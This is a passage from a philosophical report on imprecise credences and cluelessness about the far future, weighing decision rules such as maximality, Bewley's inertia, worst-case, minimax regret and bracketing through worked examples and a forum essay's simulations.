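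Dilation can make it permissible to pay to avoid learning something. Before she learns anything, she knows she will want to bet. Afterwards, maximality will permit her to bet or refuse, so she can't predict what she will do. On the member of her credal set where the first urn is all black, learning is worth £1.50 if she then bets only when the marble comes from that urn, and −50p if she then bets only when it comes from the other. Paying 10p to bet at once, without learning, is worth 90p. Neither option dominates the other, so maximality permits her to pay. Molinari (2023) gets the same result in *Trust the Evidence* with a fair coin whose painted faces hide which side is heads.

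Bradley and Steele also prove that accepting free evidence is always permissible under maximality, so that rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid it. The rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum does require her to pay in this example. After learning, she would refuse the bet because it might be worth −£1, so on that rule she should pay any fee below £1 to bet while still ignorant. Molinari adds that imprecise believers value evidence in another sense, because under two principles he proposes, they always defer to their better-informed selves, even where maximality would let them pay to stay uninformed.

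These results assume that she chooses one act at a time. Bradley and Steele compare her to Odysseus, who had to treat his own later choices as facts to work around, and so had his crew tie him to the mast. If she can choose a whole plan and keep to it, she can plan to learn which urn it is and bet whichever it is. That plan is worth £1 on every member, so it dominates paying 10p to bet in ignorance. More generally, free evidence can't hurt someone who plans, because she can plan to ignore it.

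But a plan to learn and then ignore the evidence only matches the best she could do without it. To do better on every member of her credal set, she has to use what she learns, and in the dilation case she can't. Betting only on the first urn is worth £1.50 on one extreme member and −50p on the other. Exploring has to meet an even higher standard, because trying something out usually involves some loss.

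### Ten interventions and four agents

*The learning trap*, a forum essay from July 2026, uses simulations to test exploration. It was not peer reviewed. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay, including the argument and the code. The person who posted it says he read both and reproduced the results.

In the main simulation, an agent has 500 steps and ten possible interventions. Each intervention has a fixed value per step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half do harm. The agent can also do nothing, which is worth 0. Whenever it tries an intervention, it gets a noisy reading of that intervention's value.

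Four agents face this problem. One has a single prior, the same distribution from which the true values come. At each step it draws a possible value for each intervention from its current beliefs, and it takes the highest if that is above zero. Two agents share a credal set on which the average value of an intervention runs from −1.5 to 1.5. One of them picks at random among all the options that no other option dominates. The other acts only if some intervention is worth more than nothing on every member, and otherwise keeps to the status quo. The fourth chooses interventions at random throughout, for comparison. Over 300 runs, their average totals were these:

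| Agent | Average total |
|---|---|
| Precise credences | 661 |
| Imprecise, picks freely among undominated options | 670 |
| Imprecise, keeps to the status quo | 0 |
| Picks interventions at random | About 0 |

The difference between 661 and 670 is noise. Both agents did well, since one that knew the best intervention from the start would average about 769. The agent that picked freely began with eleven undominated options, had fewer than two on average by step 100, and ended with one. The design guaranteed that the agent that kept to the status quo would never act in any of the 300 runs. Every intervention was worth −1.5 a step under the pessimistic members of its credal set, and without acting it received no evidence that could change this.

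Imprecise credences therefore reduced earnings by almost nothing here, while doing nothing whenever options were incomparable eliminated them. The result depends on both the environment and the credal set. Every prior in the set has a standard deviation of 1, which gives it only as much weight as four readings. After *n* real readings of one intervention, the highest and lowest estimates of its value differ by 12/(*n* + 4). They are 3 apart at the start, 0.5 apart after 20 readings and 0.1 apart after 116. The simulation thus excludes the priors that cause inertia, which are those that barely respond to evidence. If the set had included priors with unlimited resistance to evidence, no number of readings would have made any option dominated, and the free-picking agent would have chosen at random for all 500 steps, earning nothing on average.

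Stubborn priors also affect the comparison of plans, which the simulation doesn't make directly. Suppose, for simplicity, that a single trial reveals an intervention's exact value. Under the most pessimistic member, an intervention is worth −1.5 a step on average, but still has about one chance in fifteen of having a positive value. Trying it once loses 1.5 on average. Continuing only if its value is positive gains an average of about 0.03 for each of the remaining 499 steps, or 14.6 in total. Under this member, trying one intervention and then adapting is therefore better than never acting, and the advantage is larger under all the others.

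Adding one member with the same average but half the standard deviation makes never acting permissible. On that member, an intervention has about one chance in 740 of being worth more than nothing, and trying it brings an expected later gain of less than 0.1 for the same expected loss of 1.5. Whether a wide credal set permits abstaining therefore depends on how confident its pessimistic members are, as well as on how pessimistic they are. Noisy readings, like those in the simulation, make exploring less attractive on every member, because it takes more trials to recognize a good intervention.

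### When no feedback comes

People will never observe most of the effects that make them clueless. In the second model in *The learning trap*, which represents this situation, an agent chooses once between two actions, one of which does exactly as much good as the other does harm, and never finds out which was which. Acting on a best guess produced an average value of 0.001 over 200,000 draws, with a standard error of 0.002. Tossing a coin also averaged 0.001, and abstaining gave 0. *The learning trap* concedes that critics of cluelessness should stop defending best guesses in such a case.

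That concession is larger than the model supports. The program generates each guess independently of the truth, so guessing couldn't have done better than a coin toss. Lewis and DiGiovanni disagree about this assumption. If guesses were right 60 per cent of the time, however much was at stake, acting on them would gain about 0.16 per decision in the same model. We can't learn from the simulation whether guesses about the far future are that reliable.

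### How long exploration takes to pay

The essay's main argument against abstaining is that acting is also how people become aware of new considerations. Its third model represents this with a familiar domain of work, worth 1 per step, and an unfamiliar one. The unfamiliar domain is worth 2 per step with probability *p*; otherwise, entering it causes a one-time harm of 50. After entering once, the agent knows which is the case and can stay or return to the familiar domain.

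Let *T* be the number of steps. Abstaining, which here means staying at home, is worth *T*. If the unfamiliar domain is good, exploring is worth 2*T*, a gain of *T*. If it is bad, the agent suffers the harm of 50 and misses one step at home, a loss of 51. The expected gain from exploring is therefore

*pT* − 51(1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* is greater than 51/(*T* + 51). The essay prints a table of thresholds without this formula, and the formula matches the table to within a hundredth. With 10 steps, exploring needs an 84 per cent chance of success. With 100 steps it needs 34 per cent, and with 500 only 9 per cent.

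If the agent's credence in success instead runs from 0.15 to 0.9, the gain from exploring is smallest at 0.15, where it is 0.15*T* − 43.35. Exploring is therefore better on every credence in that range only if *T* is greater than 289.

| Chance of success | Gain with 100 steps | Gain with 289 steps | Gain with 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −28.35 | 0 | 31.65 |
| 0.5 | 24.5 | 119 | 224.5 |
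| 0.9 | 84.9 | 255 | 444.9 |

With 500 steps, maximality forbids abstaining, even though exploring will probably do harm according to some members of the credal set. Clifton's complaint about plans whose steps will all seem optional does not apply here, because once the agent has entered, it knows whether to stay, and all the members agree. Enlarging the credal set until it is rectangular also makes no difference, since the members don't disagree about what to do after the discovery and so the enlargement has no conflicting opinions to combine.

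The horizon needed is 51(1 − *p*)/*p* steps, where *p* is the lowest credence in the set. It grows quickly as *p* falls, from 969 steps at 0.05 to 5,049 at 0.01. If the set includes a credence of 0, no horizon is long enough.

A longer horizon favours exploring only because the benefit of success lasts longer than the harm of failure. Suppose that entering a bad domain does irreversible damage, so that every step from then on is worth 0, even at home. Exploring then gains *T* if it succeeds and loses *T* if it fails, so it is better than abstaining only if the chance of success is above one half, whatever the horizon. With credences from 0.15 to 0.9, abstaining is therefore always permissible. Many of the effects that matter most for the far future, above all human extinction, are irreversible.

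### DiGiovanni's replies

DiGiovanni answered the essay on the forum with three objections. He first denied ever telling anyone to default to inaction. In his view, doing nothing is as incomparable with the other options as they are with each other. The essay's claim was that this view has almost no practical effect unless people resolve incomparability in favour of the status quo. DiGiovanni replied that people can have other reasons for what they do, as Ben does when he helps hens because they are suffering now. The poster accepted that DiGiovanni's series doesn't strongly favour inaction, but still thinks the evidence gained by acting counts in favour of acting.

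Maximality permits every choice made by the agent that kept to the status quo and every choice made by the agent that picked freely, so the zero in the simulation is not the score of DiGiovanni's view. The simulation shows how much can depend on how a person habitually chooses among permitted acts, but not whether the status quo is a good tie-breaker.

DiGiovanni next objects that the essay confuses two kinds of discovery. People who engage with a problem do become aware of new considerations. The essay cites the debate about cluelessness itself, whose main ideas, it says, came from people who acted on poor guesses and ran into surprises. But to know whether an act is good on balance, a person would have to become aware of every consideration that could change the answer. That is much harder, yet in the model a single visit is enough to achieve it.

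Suppose that entering the unfamiliar domain reveals one mechanism but leaves other long-run effects in doubt. After a favourable discovery, each step of staying gains 1 over going home, plus between −3 and 3 for those other effects. On the member with a value of −3 and a chance of success of 0.15, exploring and then staying after a favourable discovery loses 0.3*T* + 43.35. The loss is 193.35 over 500 steps and grows with a longer horizon. The agent could go home whatever it discovers, but then it would have taken the risk of entering without gaining anything from it.

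The familiar domain raises a similar difficulty. The model assigns it a known value of 1 per step, with all consequences counted. If DiGiovanni is right, no domain has a known value of this kind, not even Ben's work for hens. The essay acknowledges that its models represent whether there is feedback but nothing else about consequences on a cosmic scale.

Finally, DiGiovanni grants for the sake of argument that exploring would win with enough time, but says that nobody knows how much time there is. *T* in the formula then varies across the credal set along with *p*. If *T* ranges from 100 to 500 steps, exploring loses 28.35 on the member with a 0.15 chance of success and a 100-step horizon, so it no longer dominates abstaining. For exploring to win on every member, the chance of success must be above 34 per cent on every member with a 100-step horizon.

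This objection is weaker if each member assigns probability to several horizons, because a small chance of a very long future can then justify exploring even if a short one is much more likely. The gain rises in proportion to *T*, so only the expected horizon matters, as long as the horizon and the chance of success are independent. For example, a member that assigns a 90 per cent chance to 100 steps and a 10 per cent chance to 2,500 has an expected horizon of 340, which is enough to justify exploring even if the chance of success is 0.15.

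DiGiovanni anticipated the extreme version of this argument, in which the possibility of living forever outweighs every finite horizon. He answered that if we allow unlimited benefits, we must also consider unlimited harms. The essay had already considered this and replied that abstaining might also lead to unlimited harms, which would make every option incomparable with every other. But then exploring would not dominate abstaining, so maximality would permit both.

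### How soon the feedback has to come

The poster also said that he and DiGiovanni disagree mainly about facts, such as how clueless people are and how hard it would be to become less so. He thinks practice at predicting the near and medium term would make people better at predicting the long term, and said that a poor record on those shorter forecasts would move him towards DiGiovanni's view. He complained that DiGiovanni doesn't seem to count good forecasts as evidence against that view, and asked what could happen tomorrow that would change DiGiovanni's mind. Lewis's forecasting record raised the same question of how far short-term success carries over to the long term.

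Another commenter wondered whether people should simply wait for feedback about the far future, perhaps for 1,000 years or more, but acknowledged that many other events in the meantime would obscure the result.

Exploring is also less valuable when the agent takes longer to learn. Suppose we change the third model so that the agent has to spend *D* steps in the unfamiliar domain before it learns whether the domain is good or bad, and a bad domain yields nothing during that time. The loss from a bad domain is then 50 + *D*, while a good one still gains *T*. With 500 steps and a 0.15 chance of success, exploring is better only if the agent learns which it is within 38 steps. If each step is a year, an agent with 500 years ahead of it has to find out in the first 38 whether its influence on the distant future is good or bad for exploring to be the better choice.

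## Whether a credal set can forbid all attempts at influence, and how to choose among permitted plans

So far the question has been whether a person's credences permit her never to try to influence the far future. They might also forbid her to try. Ben could then say that his credences require him to abstain, which is a much stronger claim than that they allow him to.

### When maximality forbids every attempt

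The result below and the calculations with Ben's gift are original to this report. Maximality doesn't depend on motives, so the result concerns only influence-seeking plans that, after at least one finding, would lead to different conduct than abstaining would.

Suppose a person has finitely many plans. Maximality permits any plan that is best, or tied for best, on some member of the credal set, because no other plan beats it on that member. So maximality can forbid every influence-seeking plan only if, on every member, all the best plans are abstaining ones.

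If there is only one abstaining plan, the converse also holds. If that plan alone is best on every member of the credal set, it has a higher expected value on each member than every influence-seeking plan, so it dominates them all.

With several abstaining plans, the converse can fail. Suppose the credal set has two members and there are two abstaining plans, a project for hens and a project for fish. The hen project is worth 10 on the first member and 0 on the second, and the fish project is worth 0 on the first and 10 on the second. An influence-seeking plan is worth 4 on both. An abstaining plan is best on each member, but neither animal project beats the influence-seeking plan on both, so maximality permits the influence-seeking plan. If tossing a coin between the animal projects is also an option, it is worth 5 on both members, and maximality then forbids the influence-seeking plan.

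If the influence-seeking plan is worth 6 instead, the coin no longer beats it. The plan is also best on the even average of the two members, where hens and fish are worth 5 each. A person whose credal set leaves out that average may follow the plan even though it isn't best on any member. For the converse to hold in general, the conditions of Pearce's lemma must be met, which are that lotteries over plans are allowed and the credal set is closed and convex.

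### Influence at a price

To see how much agreement this requires, suppose Ben has some say over a friend's gift to a project meant to improve the far future. As in the earlier example, each dollar does one unit of good or one unit of harm, and Ben gets a free signal that has a 60 per cent chance of being right according to every member of the credal set. After each signal he can add a dollar to the gift, remove one or leave it alone. But each change now loses 0.4 units of good, because it takes time he would have spent on his hens.

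Let *c* be the credence that funding is good. A favourable signal has a probability of 0.4 + 0.2*c*, so adding a dollar after a favourable signal contributes

0.6*c* − 0.4(1 − *c*) − 0.4(0.4 + 0.2*c*) = 0.92*c* − 0.56

to the value of a plan. By the same method, removing a dollar after an unfavourable signal contributes 0.36 − 0.92*c*. Adding one after an unfavourable signal contributes 1.08*c* − 0.84, and removing one after a favourable signal contributes 0.24 − 1.08*c*. Ben has nine plans:

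| After a favourable signal | After an unfavourable signal | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.45 | *c* = 0.55 | *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | Add | −1.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Add | Leave | −0.56 | −0.146 | −0.054 | 0.36 |
| Add | Remove | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Leave | Add | −0.84 | −0.354 | −0.246 | 0.24 |
| Leave | Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave | Remove | 0.36 | −0.054 | −0.146 | −0.56 |
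| Remove | Add | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Remove | Leave | 0.24 | −0.246 | −0.354 | −0.84 |
| Remove | Remove | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −1.4 |

If Ben's credences run from 0.45 to 0.55, leaving the gift alone beats the other eight plans on every member of his credal set, so maximality forbids every attempt at influence. The same is true for any range strictly between about 0.391 and 0.609.

If his credences run from 0 to 1, maximality permits five plans. Leaving the gift alone is best around the middle of the range. Always adding, always removing, adding only after a favourable signal, and removing only after an unfavourable one are each best on some other part of the range. Following the signal in both directions gains 0.2 but carries a penalty of 0.4, so it is now forbidden, although it beat leaving the gift alone on every credence in the set when influence carried no penalty.

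Whether maximality forbids Ben's attempts at influence depends on the cost of a change as well as the width of his credal set. If a change costs less than 0.2, following the signal has higher expected value than leaving the gift alone on every credence function in his set, so maximality forbids him to abstain however wide the set is. If a change costs more than 1, no attempt is worth its cost even if he is certain which way to push, so maximality forbids them all. Between 0.2 and 1, maximality forbids attempts only if his credences are all close enough to one half.

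Widening a credal set never makes a permitted plan forbidden, so imprecision can make abstaining permissible but can't by itself make influence impermissible. All attempts at influence are forbidden only if every credence function in the set gives each attempt a lower expected value than abstaining.

When the stakes are high, a credal set requires abstaining only if its members are nearly equal. Suppose each dollar does 1,000 units of good or harm instead of one, changing the gift still loses 0.4 units, and the signal is no better than chance. Leaving the gift alone then beats every attempt only if all of Ben's credences lie within 0.0002 of one half. Someone might hold such credences in the cases that Greaves calls simple, where there is no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. In complex cases the credences differ by far more than that, so someone who is clueless in such a case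 can't claim that her credences require her to abstain.

A credal set that forbids every attempt at influence must also forbid waiting for conclusive proof and acting only if it arrives. As in the conditional-advice argument, this plan is better than never acting if every member of the set assigns some probability to the proof arriving and acting on it would be better than not acting. If only one member assigned that any probability, maximality would permit Ben either to abstain or to wait for the proof and act on it.

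### Keeping to the status quo

When maximality permits both abstaining and influence, Ben needs another way to choose. One proposal, from economics, is the inertia assumption in Bewley's *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986). Under this assumption, a person stays with the status quo unless an alternative has a higher expected value on every probability function in her set. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) suggests that the rule suits a choice between an established medical treatment and a new one.

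Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree rarely bet with each other. Under inertia, two people bet on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it is above the highest probability the other gives it. Inertia also protects them from a money pump, in which someone pays a little to swap A for B, then swaps B for C and C for A, and ends up where she started with less money. If she swaps only when the new option is better on every member of her credal set, she can't complete this cycle.

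Suppose Ben's credences run from 0 to 1. If the status quo is to leave the gift alone, inertia requires him to leave it, because each of the four permitted alternatives does worse on some member of his credal set. But if he has been adding a dollar every year for a decade, inertia requires him to keep adding, because stopping is worse than carrying on if funding is certainly good. Bewley defines the status quo as the plan already in force, so someone who rejects a new plan carries on with the previous one, whether or not it involves influence. Inertia therefore supports continuing Dan's yearly gift to asteroid defence as much as Ben's work for hens.

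Bewley also denies that rationality requires inertia. He calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality" and says it would be equally rational to choose a plan that is incomparable with the status quo.

Inertia supports abstaining less when it applies to whole plans. In one of Bewley's versions, a person chooses an undominated plan at the start of her life, and the plan takes up new opportunities only if every plan that ignores them is dominated. If changing the gift costs less than 0.2, following the signal dominates leaving the gift alone after both signals, so Ben has to choose a plan that changes it after at least one signal. He could avoid this by applying inertia separately to each act, as the agent in the simulation did when it never left the status quo. After either signal, adding or removing a dollar could still do harm according to some member of his credal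 set, so he would do neither. He would then pass up a gain that was expected under every member when he compared whole plans.

### The worst case

Ben could also use the worst-case rule that Chandler applied to Elga's bets, and choose the plan whose lowest expected value is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard formulation in 1989, and *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012) presents it as a way to take people's aversion to uncertainty into account. Bastianello and colleagues follow the experts when they all agree and apply the worst-case rule when they don't. They also show that such choices can become inconsistent when part of the information arrives between decisions.

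In Ben's example, with credences from 0 to 1, the worst-case value is 0 for leaving the gift alone, −0.2 for following the signal, −0.56 for adding only after a favourable signal, and −1.4 for always adding. So the rule seems to favour leaving the gift alone.

That result depends on leaving out the gift itself. Suppose the friend is already giving $10 and we count everything the money does. If funding is certainly harmful, leaving the gift alone gives a total of −10, and always removing a dollar gives −9.4. If funding is certainly good, the totals are 10 and 8.6. Always removing a dollar therefore has the higher minimum, and it is the best of the nine plans by this rule. Ben should then always interfere, just as he would if he were certain that funding did harm.

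Bewley also noticed that someone who follows the rule may behave much like a person with a single probability function, unless she is equally well off in every state of the world. That exception doesn't cover the far future, which goes far better in some states than in others whatever Ben does. If he counts all consequences, the most pessimistic members of his credal set determine the worst case, and he has to do whatever is best according to them. If they imply that preventing some catastrophe is worth a great deal, he has to try to prevent it.

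### The largest regret

Minimax regret avoids this problem because it compares plans only with each other. A plan's regret on a member is how far its expected value falls below that of the best plan on that member. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Since the $10 gift adds the same amount to every plan on a given member, it does not change their regrets.

With credences from 0 to 1, leaving the gift alone has a largest regret of 0.6, because the best plan is worth 0.6 at either end of the range. The largest regret is 0.8 for following the signal, 1.16 for adding only after a favourable signal, and 2 for always adding. The rule therefore selects leaving the gift alone, but only because the range is symmetrical. If Ben's credences run from 0.3 to 1, leaving the gift alone still has a largest regret of 0.6, but adding only after a favourable signal has one of 0.368,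 so he should follow that plan instead.

Regret also depends on options Ben wouldn't choose. Suppose the range is still 0.3 to 1, but the project refuses extra money after an unfavourable signal, so Ben can no longer always add. The rule didn't recommend always adding, but that plan was the source of the 0.6 regret for leaving the gift alone at a credence of 1. Without that plan, the largest regret for leaving the gift alone is 0.36, slightly below the 0.368 for adding after a favourable signal, so the rule now recommends leaving the gift alone.

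### Setting aside the people one is clueless about

Ben could choose by inertia or by either of the two rules based on extremes, but none of these refers specifically to the hens he works for. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing choices on the beneficiaries about whom a person isn't clueless. In its version of the two charities, the malaria charity does 10 units of good for one child and Make-A-Wish does 1 for another. Future generations gain 50 units if resources last and lose 100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 0.3 if the money goes to Make-A-Wish, and anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if it goes to the malaria charity. If everyone is counted, Make-A-Wish is worth 6 and the malaria charity anything from −60 to 15, so maximality permits either. If future generations are set aside because it is unclear which charity is better for them, the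 malaria charity is better, with 10 units of good against 1.

Kollin and colleagues describe two ways to do this. On the bottom-up approach, a person sets aside each beneficiary for whom she can't tell which option is better, and adds up the effects on the rest. On the top-down approach, she finds the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom, taken together, she can compare the options. She prefers an option if it is at least as good for all of those groups and better for at least one.

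They favour the top-down approach because the bottom-up one can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose one option gives Ann 1 unit for certain, and gives 10 units to either Bob or Carol, depending on an event of unknown probability. The other gives Ann nothing, and gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Carol would not have received the 10. Whatever happens, the first option does 11 units of good and the second does 20. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob or for Carol, so the bottom-up approach counts only Ann and recommends the first. The top-down approach considers the largest group, which is all three people, and recommends the second.

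Suppose that in Ben's example the loss of 0.4 falls on the hens and the effects of funding fall on future generations. With credences from 0 to 1, he can't tell whether any of the four permitted attempts is better or worse than leaving the gift alone, either in total or for future generations. But each is worse for the hens. Both kinds of bracketing therefore favour leaving the gift alone, for the reason Ben himself gives.

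If a change does only 0.1 units of harm to the hens, then on every member of the credal set, following the signal does 0.2 units of good for future generations and 0.1 units of harm to the hens. Following the signal is then better for everyone taken together, so on the top-down approach Ben should prefer it to abstaining. Bracketing helps him decide where maximality doesn't, but the top-down version can't make a dominated plan acceptable.

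Kollin and colleagues conclude that their approach generally favours helping people in the near term, since people are usually less clueless about near effects than about distant ones. That conclusion depends on what counts as a beneficiary. Almost any act changes who will be born. If not existing has a value of zero, an act that leads to a happy life is clearly better for the person who would live it, and can't be set aside as unclear. Other acts lead to other happy lives, so the comparisons for future people conflict and may again leave the overall comparison undecided. Kollin and colleagues suggest treating regions of space and time as the beneficiaries instead. One judge of the cluelessness competition still doubted that the best-motivated versions of the approach would give much guidance, since a malaria donation seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

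Bracketing can also produce cycles. In another of their examples, two people receive these amounts in two possible states:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 and 2 | 2 and 10 |
| B | 1 and 20 | 1 and 2 |
| C | 0 and 10 | 0 and 20 |

If the probabilities of the states are completely unknown, it is unclear whether A or B is better for the second person, and likewise for B and C. The first person's interests then decide both comparisons, so A ranks above B and B above C. But C does more good than A in both states, so C ranks above A.

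To keep such a cycle from leading someone into a series of bad trades, Kollin and colleagues have her first discard every plan that she would at some point have reason to abandon for one with better total consequences, then apply bracketing only to the remaining plans. They admit that this method may not always require her to gather information that would make more of the future comparable, even when it seems she should. This is a serious gap for Ben, because he has to decide whether to gather such information.

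### Other moral reasons

Ben could also choose on moral grounds other than total consequences. In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni suggest that someone with several permitted plans might pick the one that respects more deontological constraints, rules such as "don't lie" that hold even when breaking them would do more good. They also mention the worst-case and regret rules, and say that avoiding dominated plans doesn't by itself favour any of these ways of choosing.

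Moral reasons of this kind don't always favour abstaining. Ben has a reason to leave the gift alone if he promised never to interfere with his friend's giving, but he has a reason to use the signal if he promised to review the gift every year in light of new evidence.

Such reasons are also hard to weigh against total consequences. Suppose Ben gives 90 per cent weight to total consequences and 10 per cent to a view on which interfering is as bad as losing 2 units of good. With credences from 0 to 1, always adding a dollar then scores between −1.46 and 0.34, so it remains incomparable with leaving the gift alone. The credences disagree so widely about consequences that the other view can't settle the comparison. One way around this is to apply bracketing to moral views instead of beneficiaries. Ben would set aside the view that can't rank the two plans and follow the one that can.

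### When the second criterion prefers a forbidden plan

Such criteria can conflict with maximality, as the LessWrong thread about the essay showed with the friend's $1,000 donation. Suppose the adviser's other criterion ranks silence first, always saying "good" second, and advice that follows the finding last. Maximality rules out silence because following the finding dominates it. Her other criterion then prefers always saying "good" to following the finding, so she says "good". But that plan is incomparable with silence in terms of total consequences, and it is worse by her other criterion.

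If her only options had been silence and always saying "good", she would have stayed silent. Adding the option of following the finding makes her switch to "good", even though she doesn't take the new option. Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The objector admitted that the problem isn't specific to plans. It can arise whenever A dominates B, neither is comparable with C, and the second criterion ranks B above C and C above A. But the case still made imprecise credences combined with maximality seem less attractive.

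One of the essay's authors replied that Clifton and DiGiovanni had in mind cases where every option the second criterion permits is also permissible when judged by its total consequences. He wasn't sure what to do in other cases. He also asked what would be less strange than saying "good", and whether the objection was to having incomparable options at all or to this way of choosing among them. The objector said it was at least a bit of both.

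The worst-case and regret rules meet the restriction in the reply, because neither can rank a dominated plan above the plan that dominates it. If one plan has a higher expected value than another on every member of the credal set, its lowest expected value can't be lower and its largest regret can't be larger. The difficulty arises for criteria that ignore expected value, such as intervening as rarely as possible or keeping to moral constraints, which are the criteria most likely to appeal to someone who wants to abstain.

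Bewley's inertia suggests a less strange choice. If the adviser treats silence as the status quo, she may leave it only for a plan that is better on every member of her credal set. Following the finding meets that condition but always saying "good" does not, so she follows the finding. This works only if dominance may override her other criterion, which ranked following the finding last. If she ranked it last because it would mean breaking a promise, she may reasonably want the promise to count against the improvement over silence.

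### How much weight being best on one member deserves

The same conflict came up in the discussion of Thornley's rule, which forbids acts that aren't best on any member of the credal set and permits acts that are uniquely best on at least one. Clifton calls being best on one member "a very thin form of support". For someone working at a relatively responsible AI company, he says, staying may be best on one reasonable probability function but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton is reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible moral views.

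Clifton describes a choice between three acts. Common-sense morality strongly favours A, while B and C are mediocre by its standards. But A isn't best on any member of the credal set. B is uniquely best on one member and terrible on another, and C is the reverse. Clifton thinks that someone who gives weight to both common-sense morality and total consequences should at least be permitted to choose A.

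Thornley agrees, and says his rule allows it. The rule only covers what is permissible if total consequences are all that matter. On that view it is wrong not to push one person in front of a trolley to save five, but refusing may still be permissible once we consider other moral views. He advises a clueless person to rule out any act that his rule permits but that violates a moral constraint, and then to choose freely among the rest. He would choose whatever is best on the credences he would give if forced to name numbers. On this approach, Ben should leave the gift alone if his number were 0.5, and add a dollar after a favourable signal if it were 0.65.

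Thornley's answer also lets a person abstain when maximality forbids it, if she has a strong enough moral reason. The more good she gives up by abstaining, the stronger that reason must be. When Ben loses 0.1 units of good by making a change and a dollar does one unit of good or harm, leaving the gift alone is 0.1 units worse than following the signal on every member of his credal set. A minor promise to his friend might outweigh that. If a dollar does 1,000 units of good or harm, leaving the gift alone is 199.9 units worse on every member, and a minor promise is no longer a good enough reason to ignore the signal.
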